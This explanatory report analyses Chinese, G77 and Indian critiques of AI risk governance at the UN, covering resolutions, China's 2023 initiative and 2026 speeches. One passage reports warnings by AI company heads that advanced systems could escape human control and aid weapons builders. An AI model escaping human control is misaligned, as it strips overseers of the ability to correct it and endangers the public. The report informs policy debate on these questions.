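# Chinese and Global South critiques of AI risk governance at the United Nations

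## The forums, the groups of states and four objections

Governments at the United Nations argue about how to control artificial intelligence, and much of the argument is about who writes the rules. China and many developing countries in the Global South (a loose political term for Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific) say that the countries and companies leading in AI also decide its rules, terms of access and priorities. They disagree on whether safety limits are part of the problem.

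Pakistan took up that question on 23 September 2026, at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security that France had convened. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) places the speech by Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, in the middle of the debate. Dar said that Pakistan took seriously the calls to "pace" frontier AI, which means slowing or coordinating the development of ever more capable systems, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". According to the fullest press account, Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he argued that if a few set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would worsen and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion. He also said that because everyone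 would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, a handful of companies or governments could not alone decide how to manage them.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of two leading American AI companies, warned the same meeting that advanced systems could escape human control, help people build biological weapons and concentrate power in too few hands, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). A year earlier, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had given the Council a similar list that also included cyberattacks and disinformation, according to the meeting summary in the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. Frontier risk is the common term for severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as aid to weapons builders, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. Catastrophic risk is the part of frontier risk that involves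 mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control. An engineered pandemic would be both, but a cyberattack that stopped a country's bank payments for a week would be only a frontier risk. Both lists also included concentration of power, a worry the company heads shared with Dar.

Incumbents are the states and companies that already lead in AI models, chips and computing power. The United States and its largest technology companies are the clearest examples. China, which competes with them for the lead, is both an incumbent and a critic of incumbents. Most other states ask for capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure, data, finance and institutions a country needs to build, use and govern AI. At the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would urge member states to create a Global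 Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, according to Dawn's *Don't let AI shape humanity's future*.

Developing countries negotiate at the UN largely through the Group of 77, or G77, which was founded by 77 states in 1964 and now has more than 130 members. China does not consider itself a member but supports the group's joint statements, which are therefore issued in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". The group never votes, according to *Action Phase*, a UN guide to Assembly procedure. A joint statement therefore contains whatever no member objected to strongly enough to block, and an outsider cannot tell from it who asked for which sentence. Views vary across the Global South. In the speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix collected, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed the Global Dialogue and a capacity-building fund, while President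 Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents.

### What the UN bodies can do

All 193 member states have one vote each in the General Assembly, which can discuss almost any question within the scope of the UN Charter. Most of its resolutions are recommendations. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* links the search for wide agreement to this, because governments are more likely to carry out a non-binding resolution if they agreed to it. Some resolutions are binding, depending on their nature, as the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly* explains. For example, the Assembly sets what each state must pay towards the UN budget. It can also create new bodies, and for AI it has created a 40-member scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It cannot require a company to test a model before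 release or a government to license chip exports.

The General Assembly's six Main Committees do much of its detailed work, debating the items it gives them and recommending draft resolutions, though some items go straight to the full Assembly. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, the First Committee deals with disarmament and international security, and the Second with economic and financial questions. Autonomous weapons therefore come up in the First Committee, and technology for development in the Second. A civilian AI model that could help someone design a pathogen doesn't fit neatly into either committee's subject, which is one reason UN texts on AI rarely treat weapons, development and frontier risk together.

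The Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, which means without a vote. Consensus requires only that no delegation formally object. The United Nations guide lists several reasons a government with considerable objections may keep quiet, for example because the great majority wants the text or because the government would rather not choose a side in public. A single formal objection blocks consensus, so sponsors give up wording that might provoke one.

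In a recorded vote, by contrast, the secretariat writes down how each delegation voted. Most questions need a simple majority of those voting yes or no. Questions the Charter treats as important, including recommendations on peace and security, need two thirds, and abstentions do not count towards either total. A recorded vote shows who dissented, but delegations sometimes force one to show how isolated an opponent is, so the voting record also depends on which disputes delegations chose to put to a vote.

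According to the same guide, the UN originally took all its decisions by vote, and the preference for consensus grew out of dissatisfaction with voting, especially among developing countries, although they now hold most of the votes. A likely reason is that a majority gains little from passing a recommendation if the states with the money and the technology have voted against it.

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto a resolution. The Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and Pakistan holds one of those seats until the end of 2026. Under the Charter all UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council, unlike the Assembly, could impose limits on a state against its will. It used such powers broadly in 2001, when it passed resolution 1373 and built the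 counter-terrorism machinery that Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes. Much of what the Council does has less force. It issues presidential statements, which need the agreement of all fifteen members, and holds briefings, such as the one that Dar addressed, at which states and guests make speeches. Even a statement can be hard to agree on. Global Issues mentions reportedly tense talks over new wording on technology in a text about terrorism.

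The US veto makes a binding resolution on AI very unlikely for now. Business Standard's *For humanity's sake, please control the AI we created* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the September meeting that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure. The Council is also an awkward place to complain of exclusion. Its permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, as the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, points out. At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and "digital hegemony", but China has a permanent seat, while no African or Latin American state does.

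### Four objections

Speakers at the UN often combine several complaints about incumbents. Separating these complaints makes it easier to see what a given government is asking for and what would satisfy it.

The representation objection is that a minority of states writes the rules for AI in bodies where most others have no seat. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that every state must have the opportunity to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them all. Critics often raise this objection about the AI safety summits, to which the host country invites a limited number of governments and companies.

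The access objection is that export controls, monopolies or closed technology keep other countries from developing AI. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council in September 2025 that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", as Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* reports.

The priority objection is that attention to speculative or distant harms crowds out development and the harms people already suffer. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, before listing what AI could do for health care, education and farming. The word "paranoia" goes further than the objection requires, because a government can accept that a distant danger is real and still think it takes up too much of the agenda.

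The gatekeeping objection has a strong form, that safety limits already protect the leaders' advantage, and a weaker one, that they could come to do so. Dar's warning about pacing is an example of the weaker form. The limits in question are measures such as those in an appeal that Finland and Norway launched two days before he spoke. It called for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and by the Norwegian government's count 22 leaders supported it at the launch, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Such measures might favour incumbents. A pause in development preserves the ranking at the time it begins. A demanding safety test costs a company with thousands of engineers relatively little but may keep a small new laboratory out of the market. Whether that happens depends on the design of the rule, for instance on whether it applies only to the largest systems and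 on who pays for the tests.

These objections are independent of one another. A government can fully accept that AI poses catastrophic risks, such as a future model helping a terrorist group start a pandemic, and still complain that it had no seat where others agreed the safety standards. It can also complain that export controls deny its universities the chips they need, and that international meetings spend their time on pandemics while neglecting fraud and job losses. None of these complaints implies that the safety standards are unnecessary or that they serve anyone's commercial interest. The remedies also differ, since joining a standards body would not lift export controls, and being able to download a model would not give a government a vote on standards.

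Of the four objections, only the gatekeeping one is aimed at safety limits themselves, and a government that raises it may still believe that AI is dangerous. Dar, who warned of gatekeeping, said in the same speech that humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, according to Geo News. Fu Cong combined his attack on cliques with a call for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, Hürriyet Daily News reports.

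Dismissing the danger is a separate position, and the most prominent speaker to take it in September 2026 was President Donald Trump, the leader of an incumbent state. He told the UN that the risks of AI were vastly overblown, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). His government's stance counts against the strong form of the gatekeeping objection. If global safety limits plainly protected the leaders in AI, one would expect Washington to want them, but it refused them. The objection could still hold, because Altman and Amodei did ask for international standards, and a rule could protect their companies from new rivals even if the White House opposed it.

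### Kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on what governments want and on whether they act accordingly. Each has a characteristic weakness.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated texts | Wording that governments were willing to let pass | Consensus hides dissent |
| Speeches | The position that a government wants others to hear | Words cost little |
| Scholarship | The full reasoning behind an objection | Scholars do not speak for governments |
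| Votes and seats | Which side a state took, and who has a place in a body | A vote covers a whole text, so the motive stays unclear; a seat may bring little influence |
| Domestic laws | Risks that a government will regulate at some cost to its own firms | Authorities may not enforce them |
| Safety pledges | What a state or company will promise in public | Usually nobody can compel the signatory to comply |
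| Capabilities | What a state stands to gain or lose from a limit | An interest does not prove a motive, and measurements of AI age fast |

Speeches are the most plentiful of these. The Bangladeshi foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the Assembly's debate in September 2026, counted 128 delegations that had raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to The Straits Times. His figure is good evidence of interest, but it does not show what any of the delegations would give up to get the rules they asked for.

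Press reports add errors of their own, as with Dar's speech. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026), which uses an account from Pakistan's state news agency, omits the condition about a few setting the pace. Dar therefore appears to predict flatly that a safety agenda "would turn into" technological exclusion, a much harsher claim than the one Geo News reports. Both outlets also date the speech to Thursday 24 September, although the Council met on the Wednesday. Omitting an "if" can make a government appear to hold the strong form of the gatekeeping objection when it holds the weak one.

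Laws and votes usually commit a government to more than a speech does, and they are most informative when compared with what it says. If a state condemns foreign safety limits as exclusion but requires its own companies to test their models before release, and enforces that rule, it probably objects to who sets the limits, not to having limits. The absence of such a rule is harder to interpret, because the government may doubt the danger, or it may have no advanced AI companies to regulate and too few officials to do the work.

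## What China's initiative and the 2024 capacity-building resolution say

Two texts set out China's position at the UN. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's own statement of what it wants. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on capacity-building, which China proposed and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. The resolution is the better guide to how much of China's position other governments would accept. Some speeches by Chinese ambassadors in 2026 are sharper than either text.

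### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023), Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the initiative to UN members, and it became document A/78/565. Member states do not vote on such letters, which are not binding. Zhang placed the letter under five items of the Assembly's agenda, including those on biological weapons and on criminal uses of information technology, although the initiative contains no mention of pathogens.

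In three general opening paragraphs, China describes AI as a source of huge opportunities as well as "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", and asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". Chinese officials still use that formula. It comes close to the priority objection, but asking for equal emphasis on two aims is not the same as complaining that one of them gets too much attention.

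China then makes eleven suggestions, beginning with the general aim that AI should increase human wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change. It next asks AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and it opposes using AI to spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems". That clause protects each government's power to decide what an AI product may do within its borders. This is equally useful to governments that censor the press and those that worry about foreign meddling in their elections. In the next clause, China addresses misuse by terrorists and organised criminals and asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI.

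A single clause on equality contains most of the complaints about incumbents, which amount to the access objection. China wants all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, to have equal rights to develop and use AI. It wants them to share knowledge and release AI technologies as open source, so that anyone can use and modify them. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". At the UN, "unilateral coercive measures" usually means sanctions and trade restrictions that a state imposes without a Security Council mandate.

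Xi made his announcement a day after the United States tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China, as the International Business Times pointed out, but the clause is better read as an answer to a year of American policy than to that one step. The controls dated from October 2022, and China had been making the complaint for months. South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’* reports that in July 2023 Zhang told the Security Council that "a certain developed country" was trying to create "exclusive clubs" and barriers. Officials are also unlikely to have drafted eleven clauses for their president overnight.

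China's safety proposals are mostly in the clause on testing. It proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" that treats tiers and categories of system differently. China also wants developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, ensure that it "always remains under human control", and build it so that others can review, monitor and trace it. These proposals would limit developers, and the demand for human control bears directly on frontier risk, but the clause lacks most of what would make them a rule. It doesn't name a body to run the tests or define the risk levels, and it has no provision for systems that fail.

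The testing clause is also in tension with the call for open-source release. After publishing a model that anyone can download and alter, a developer can no longer monitor every copy or take the model back. The initiative contains both demands but no suggestion of how to reconcile them.

Four other clauses would look familiar in a Western government's AI strategy. They cover privacy and data security, discrimination, ethical review and accountability, and the use of AI to manage AI risks.

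China raises the representation objection in the initiative's last clause. It wants to "increase the representation and voice of developing countries in global AI governance" and calls for equal rights, equal opportunities and "equal rules" for all countries. It then supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. This wording is cautious, since a government can support discussions for years without agreeing to an institution. An earlier clause recommends a gradual approach, decisions by consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". An institution that worked on those terms could have little power over a state that disagreed with it, including China.

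The phrase "equal rules" may matter more for safety than it seems. Read strictly, it would rule out any arrangement that let some countries build the most capable systems and forbade the rest, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear weapons, but it would allow a strict limit that applied to everyone. The gatekeeping objection does not appear in the initiative, since none of the eleven clauses describes testing or human control as a way to preserve anyone's lead.

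### Resolution 78/311

Fu Cong, Zhang's successor, introduced the draft resolution on behalf of 18 other countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and Singapore, according to the state-run newspaper China Daily. The United States became a co-sponsor at the last minute, and the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 1 July 2024.

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) opens with a long preamble that gives reasons for the resolution and limits it to civilian AI. The 15 operative paragraphs that follow set out what the Assembly decides or asks for. In the first, it resolves to bridge the divides in AI between and within countries. It then encourages governments to include AI in their national development plans, asks for more finance and technical help for developing countries, and calls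 for removing obstacles such as poor internet connections.

The fifth paragraph is the most specific about what help might include, listing training, technical assistance, joint research laboratories, AI capacity-building centres and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". It is addressed to developed countries in particular and to "those developing countries in a position to do so". China, which describes itself as a developing country, therefore put itself among the likely donors. The sixth paragraph calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI systems that are safe, secure and trustworthy. In the seventh, the Assembly encourages states to weigh benefits and risks when they expand the use of open-source AI, protect linguistic diversity in training data, counteract algorithmic bias and enable fair competition.

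Much of the rest of the resolution is about who should do the work. The Assembly asks governments and companies to remove barriers that women, people with disabilities, Indigenous peoples and the poor face, and asks UN agencies and development banks to help within their existing mandates. It supports a central role for the UN in "international development cooperation". In the final paragraph, it asks the Secretary-General to report on the obstacles developing countries face. The report is due at the session that began in September 2025 and must be produced "within existing resources". This is the resolution's only definite task with a deadline. In the other paragraphs, the Assembly encourages or calls for action but provides no money.

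The resolution leaves out much of what was in China's initiative, either because China gave it up or because it never tried to get it. The initiative's opposition to exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures is gone. Instead, the preamble expresses concern that AI development could be hindered by "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter. Both governments could accept that line because Washington considers its export controls lawful and Beijing considers them unlawful. Equal rights to develop AI became "equal opportunities", with a reminder to respect intellectual property. The resolution also omits a UN institution to govern AI and adds a mention of risks to the passages on open source.

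China, the resolution's main sponsor, used the text against American policy on the day the United States signed on to it. After the resolution was adopted without a vote, Fu gave reporters his reading of the business paragraph. He said that an inclusive business environment was important, that American sanctions did not align with that principle, and that the United States should lift them. He added that such measures could split the world's AI standards and rules.

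China Daily gives only Fu's account of the American decision, and he thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the process. The wording suggests that co-sponsoring was easy because the paragraph on business names no country or measure, technology transfers require the owner's agreement, military uses are excluded, and nobody has to pay anything. Reciprocity probably also helped, because China had co-sponsored an American resolution on AI three months earlier.

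### The American resolution of March 2024

That earlier text is UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. More than 120 countries sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously on 21 March 2024. When China's resolution followed in July, Fu called the two complementary, saying the American one was "more general" and the Chinese one focused more on capacity-building.

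The two texts have much in common. Both cover only civilian AI and open with a resolve to bridge the AI divide. Both call for technology transfer on mutually agreed terms and support the "effective, equitable and meaningful participation and representation" of developing countries in bodies that govern AI. The United States had already sponsored the representation objection in this general form, and disagreement starts when someone proposes a particular body and number of seats.

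The American text goes much further on safety. It encourages states to promote testing AI systems and mitigating their risks during design and before deployment and use. It also covers incident reporting by users and outsiders, continuous risk monitoring, physical security, labels for AI-generated content and human oversight of automated decisions. China's resolution has no comparable provisions. Its preamble recognises that the improper or malicious use of AI, for example "without adequate safeguards", could pose "potential risks and challenges", but doesn't list them. The corresponding American passage lists several, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to reliable information, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors".

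The two texts also differ in how much detail they give on human rights. Both call for respect for human rights, and China's does so several times. In the American resolution, the Assembly also asks governments to give up any AI system they could not run without breaking international human rights law, or that puts people's rights at undue risk. China co-sponsored that resolution but did not repeat the request in its own text.

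The American resolution encourages states to develop business rules that create an "enabling ecosystem" for innovation and entrepreneurship, which is mainly about what a government does for companies on its own territory. The Chinese resolution uses the word "non-discriminatory," which also covers how governments treat one another's companies. Fu could bring in sanctions on that point.

The American resolution contains the closest thing to a gatekeeping clause in either text. Its second paragraph stresses that the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy AI should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation and equitable access". The wording evidently reflects a concern that a safety standard could hinder access, which is the weaker form of the gatekeeping objection. Every member state let the sentence pass in March 2024, with the United States as lead sponsor, so the concern was already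 acceptable language at the UN when China left it out of its own resolution in July.

The thin safety content of 78/311 does not show that China was indifferent to safety, since the resolution was about capacity-building and China had supported the American resolution in March. The choice of subject is still some evidence of China's priorities. China had proposed a testing system in October 2023, but its first AI resolution at the Assembly focused on access and development assistance. The preamble also calls the eradication of poverty "the greatest global challenge" for sustainable development, a stock UN phrase that the American resolution does not use. The choice fits a mild version of the priority objection, but it fits equally well with a belief that the American resolution had already dealt with safety.

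### From the texts to the speeches of 2026

In speeches, where no other delegation has to agree to the wording, China again raised the complaints that had been left out of the resolution. In December 2024, Fu told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not determine the global governance of AI, and that China firmly opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" (China Daily, 2024).

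Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke on 6 July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue, in a discussion on bridging AI divides. He defined digital sovereignty as the right of countries to choose AI products independently "without being coerced into taking sides", according to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). In the 2023 initiative, sovereignty meant that a foreign supplier must obey the buyer's laws. Jia's definition adds that the supplier's competitors must not pressure the buyer to choose them. Having more sellers to choose from benefits countries with no AI industry of their own, and it benefits China as one of the sellers. The access objection began as a complaint that China could not buy American chips, and here it extended to pressure on other countries not to buy Chinese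 AI.

The summary contains little about risk beyond a wish for a "secure, and reliable" digital future. The discussion was about the gap between countries, so little can be inferred from this omission.

Fu's speech to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 covered risk and exclusion together. *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, gives the most detailed account. Fu began with countries' right to choose their AI technology, products and services. He said that exclusive "small circles" and pressure to pick a side slowed technical progress, harmed the development of smaller countries and risked splitting the world into incompatible standards, which would endanger security everywhere.

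He then asked for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI's "inherent and derived" risks, meaning those that arise within the technology and those that follow from its use. He wanted firm action against terrorists and criminal groups who misuse AI. On military AI, he asked for caution to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, and said humans must always make the final decision. The speech ended with calls for the UN to be the main channel for governance, for developing countries to have a stronger voice, and for a global framework as soon as possible. It also included an invitation to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China had just launched in Shanghai.

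The most widely repeated line was that AI "should not become rich countries' and rich people's game", in the English version from the news service dpa-AFX. Global Times' *China calls for preventing AI from becoming ‘a game’* reports that Fu had already used much the same words at a UN meeting in May 2026, when he was discussing the participation of the Global South. In September he again connected the line with representation and the divide between countries. The surrounding passage does not discuss tests or safety standards.

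Fu's harshest sentence was about "digital hegemony", and accounts of it differ. Xinhua omits it. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), a Hong Kong report that relays China's state broadcaster, quotes him as saying that exclusive circles and forced side-taking serve individual major powers' attempt to monopolise their technological advantage. CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), which relays Politico in Russian, applies the accusation to the position opposed to China's, which in that article is the American refusal of global governance. In that version, Fu was accusing Washington of protecting its lead by rejecting limits, the reverse of the gatekeeping objection. The Hong Kong report is safer to rely on because it gives the whole sentence in Chinese, with an explicit subject. Neither version applies the accusation to safety limits.

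Fu went further on 24 November 2026, in a Council debate on conflict and technological change. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he asked states to protect every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and to "avoid overstretching the concept of national security, erecting technological barriers, and inciting bloc confrontation". Accusing a government of overstretching national security amounts to calling its stated reason for a restriction partly a pretext.

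| Text or speech | Representation | Access | Priority | Gatekeeping | Limits that China endorses in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | More voice for developing countries; talks on a UN institution | Equal rights to develop AI; no exclusive groups, monopolies or coercive measures | None: development and security get equal weight | None | Testing by risk level; human control; traceable systems |
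| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Meaningful participation in governance | Non-discriminatory business environment; agreed technology transfer | Mild: poverty is the greatest challenge | None | Mention of safeguards and of open-source risks |
| Jia, July 2026 | UN as main channel | Free choice of AI products | Mild: focus on capacity-building | None | A general wish for secure AI |
| Fu, September 2026 | More voice for developing countries; UN as main channel | No small circles or forced choice of sides | None: development and security get equal weight | Charge of protecting a lead, aimed at exclusive circles | Regulation; emergency response; human final decision on military uses |
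| Fu, November 2026 | UN as main channel | No technological barriers | None | Charge that states overstretch national security | Responsible use and governance |

### Exclusion or safety limits

The case for reading these texts as a gatekeeping objection depends on export controls. The United States justifies its chip controls by national security, but someone who fears that advanced AI will help its owners build weapons could defend the same controls as a way to stop a dangerous capability from spreading. If the controls count as safety limits, then China has held the strong form of the objection for years. Fu claimed in his November speech that security is a pretext, and in his September speech he gave the motive as a monopoly of technological advantage. The Chinese language makes it easier to treat security controls as safety limits, since one word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security.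 In Argumenty i Fakty's *Открыто и совместно. Только так можно использовать ИИ ради общего блага*, Zhang Hanhui, China's ambassador to Russia, also says that certain states build walls and force others to choose sides to keep their dominant position.

State media sometimes go further than the diplomats. *Rise of new form of ‘digital colonialism’ in AI era*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Global Times, argues that a few Western countries are turning their early lead in chips, cloud computing, models and technical standards into "rule-setting power". A reader could easily extend that argument to safety standards, but the piece is not a government document, and its examples are American export packages and the concentration of computing power.

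The other reading is that China objects to exclusion and denied technology but accepts the need to control risk. Most of the wording supports this. Chinese officials in these texts criticize barriers, monopolies, closed groups and pressure to take sides. They never criticize tests before release, independent evaluation or human control, some of which China itself proposed in 2023. China also warned at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, that AI must not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

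Chinese statements from 2026 also treat AI's risks as serious. Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* reports that the foreign ministry said, a week before the September debate, that China took AI's inherent and secondary risks seriously. The authorities had issued a new version of their AI safety framework the day before. In May the Global Times editorial *Make AI governance a new 'intersection' for global cooperation* repeated an American columnist's scenario, in which two people in a cave attack a country's critical infrastructure with a laptop and the latest models, and added that this was "not alarmist talk". Fu told the Council that technology giants should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to dpa-AFX. He would have had little reason to demand this if he saw regulation mainly as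 a way to protect those companies.

The second reading is therefore stronger for safety limits in the ordinary sense of testing, evaluation and human control. The first is right about export controls, and China has said so fairly openly. Much of the disagreement between the two readings disappears when one considers these measures separately.

The controls China has supported so far restrict it very little. The tests it backs have no threshold, examiner or penalty, and the initiative's provisions on consensus and respect for national differences would let each government keep its own practice. China would find it harder to support measures that would stop or slow a particular Chinese company, such as an inspection by foreign evaluators or an agreed pause in training. Neither the initiative nor resolution 78/311 mentions a pause. The closest China comes in either document to setting a condition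 for accepting one is its 2023 demand for "equal rules".

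## What the Group of 77 and India argue

China supports the joint statements of the Group of 77, but the group's language on AI is milder than China's own. Uruguay, which chairs the group in 2026, spoke for it at preparatory sessions in New York on 8 and 13 May and at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6–7 July. None of the three statements contains China's complaints about monopolies, exclusive groups or coercive measures. The Group of 77 (2026) came closest on 8 May, when it said that measures restricting technology flows risked widening the AI divide and "must be carefully examined". That wording would allow the United States to keep its export controls after reviewing them.

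India belongs to the Group of 77 and supports its statements. In its own speeches, India speaks more bluntly about export controls than the group does and says more openly that risk should not dominate the agenda.

### What the joint statements ask for

The Group of 77 made its longest list of requests on 8 May. It wanted access to computing power, data and foundational models (large general-purpose models that other developers build on). It also asked for better electricity and internet connections, joint research, and finance that was "adequate, predictable and accessible". It complained that a small number of countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control most of what AI development requires. That description largely leaves out China, although China is also an established AI power.

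The group changed the terms it sought for technology transfer within a week. The General Assembly had asked in resolution 78/311 for transfers on mutually agreed terms, which let the owner of a technology refuse. On 8 May the group called for "fair and equitable" terms. On 13 May the Group of 77 (2026) asked for "concessional and preferential" terms, which are better than a buyer would get on the open market. In Geneva the Group of 77 (2026) asked for technology transfer without specifying terms.

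The group was more cautious about money. In July it said financing should become an integral part of AI governance but asked for "innovative voluntary financing options", so no government would have to pay. None of the three statements gives a sum. They also don't mention the Global Fund for AI that António Guterres is promoting, although he told the group's foreign ministers in September that their support for a fund was important, according to WAM's *UN Secretary-General urges G77, China to advance financial, climate, technological justice* (2026).

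The group also defends "policy space", a government's freedom to choose its own policies. It wants AI rules to "support, rather than constrain, development pathways", and asks for a stronger voice in standard-setting and help taking part in AI meetings. In Geneva it called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". This is a mild version of the priority objection, because it puts development first without dismissing any danger as speculative.

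The South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, used almost the same phrase in July but asked for more. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) said that governments should make technology transfer mandatory, treat AI training data as a sovereign resource and set up the Global Fund. It also said that countries should promote open-source AI so that they would not depend on one company's products. The South Centre's director, Correa, had made a similar case in his own name in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (2024), which called the passages on open models and a non-discriminatory business environment a crucial part of resolution 78/311.

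The South Centre was more specific about safety than the G77. It asked that developing countries take part in setting "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks" and receive help building institutions that can test and verify AI systems. A government that asks for this wants to do some of the testing itself, so the request fits the objection about representation much better than the one about gatekeeping.

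### Safety in the joint statements

The group also made its firmest statement about risk on 8 May: "Voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks." The statement supports going beyond voluntary rules, but the context suggests that the group mostly had in mind harms that people already suffer. It had just expressed concern about biased algorithms, lack of transparency, and the use of AI for surveillance and manipulation, and it went on to ask for safeguards against "discrimination, bias, exclusion and other potential harms". European law uses "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, so a reader who knows that law might instead take the statement as a call for binding limits on frontier AI.

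Five days later, when the agenda was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, the group asked for meaningful human oversight, especially where AI affects people's rights and well-being, and for stronger ways to hold technology companies to account. It brought up job losses and complained that none of the Dialogue's planned themes covered AI's environmental impact, such as the energy and water that data centres use. It also rejected any "one-size-fits-all model" of governance and warned against standards "that many countries may lack the capacity to implement".

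The group's statement in Geneva had only one short paragraph on safety. In it, the group called transparency, accountability, human oversight and safeguards against bias "essential", then added that countries needed concrete support to apply these principles. This is a reasonable point about poor states, because a ministry with three people working on digital policy cannot audit a large model, even if its government sincerely believes in oversight.

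The group never mentions biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. It also takes no position on testing before release, independent evaluation of the most capable models, or slowing their development. The omission on 8 May means little, because that session was about AI's social and economic effects and the gap between countries. Safety was on the agenda on 13 May, so the omission that day is better evidence of what the group treats as urgent, though it doesn't show that the members deny the danger.

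### One text for more than 130 governments

A joint statement contains only what no member blocked. If it omits a subject, the members may have disagreed about it, nobody may have raised it, or the negotiators may have preferred to spend their few minutes on finance.

Individual members' speeches in September 2026 differed more than the group's common text suggests. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called AI "the most urgent frontier" and asked for safeguards to keep people in control, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN*. Javier Milei of Argentina objected to government control over AI innovation because it gave some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", as Jahangir and Hendrix report. Argentina is also a member of the group, though Milei's position is hard to reconcile with the group's sentence about voluntary approaches.

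Members also raise interests that the joint text barely covers. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said that the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others made decisions about AI. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo linked AI to the minerals they export, which the industry needs. The group's May statement mentions the extraction of critical minerals only as an environmental burden.

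A government can also support the joint statement and then add its own, as India did on 19 June 2026, when the Assembly met the two co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), aligned India with the G77 statement that Uruguay had delivered. He then said that AI's risks deserved rigorous examination but should not become the Panel's "sole focus". He asked the Panel to give equal attention to how developing countries could benefit, and to avoid "policy prescription". Such additions show a government's priorities better than the joint text does, because the government does not need the rest of the group to agree to them.

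### India's position

India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told the General Assembly on 26 September 2026 that India believed in "the right of each nation" to shape its AI ecosystem. NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem* reports that he included in this right developing a country's own models and choosing how to use them. Like China's demand for "equal rules", that right would conflict with reserving frontier models for a few countries, but not with a safety test for every developer. Jaishankar did not discuss either case. He said the misuse of AI was "sharpening bias, and diluting mutual respect", but did not mention frontier risk.

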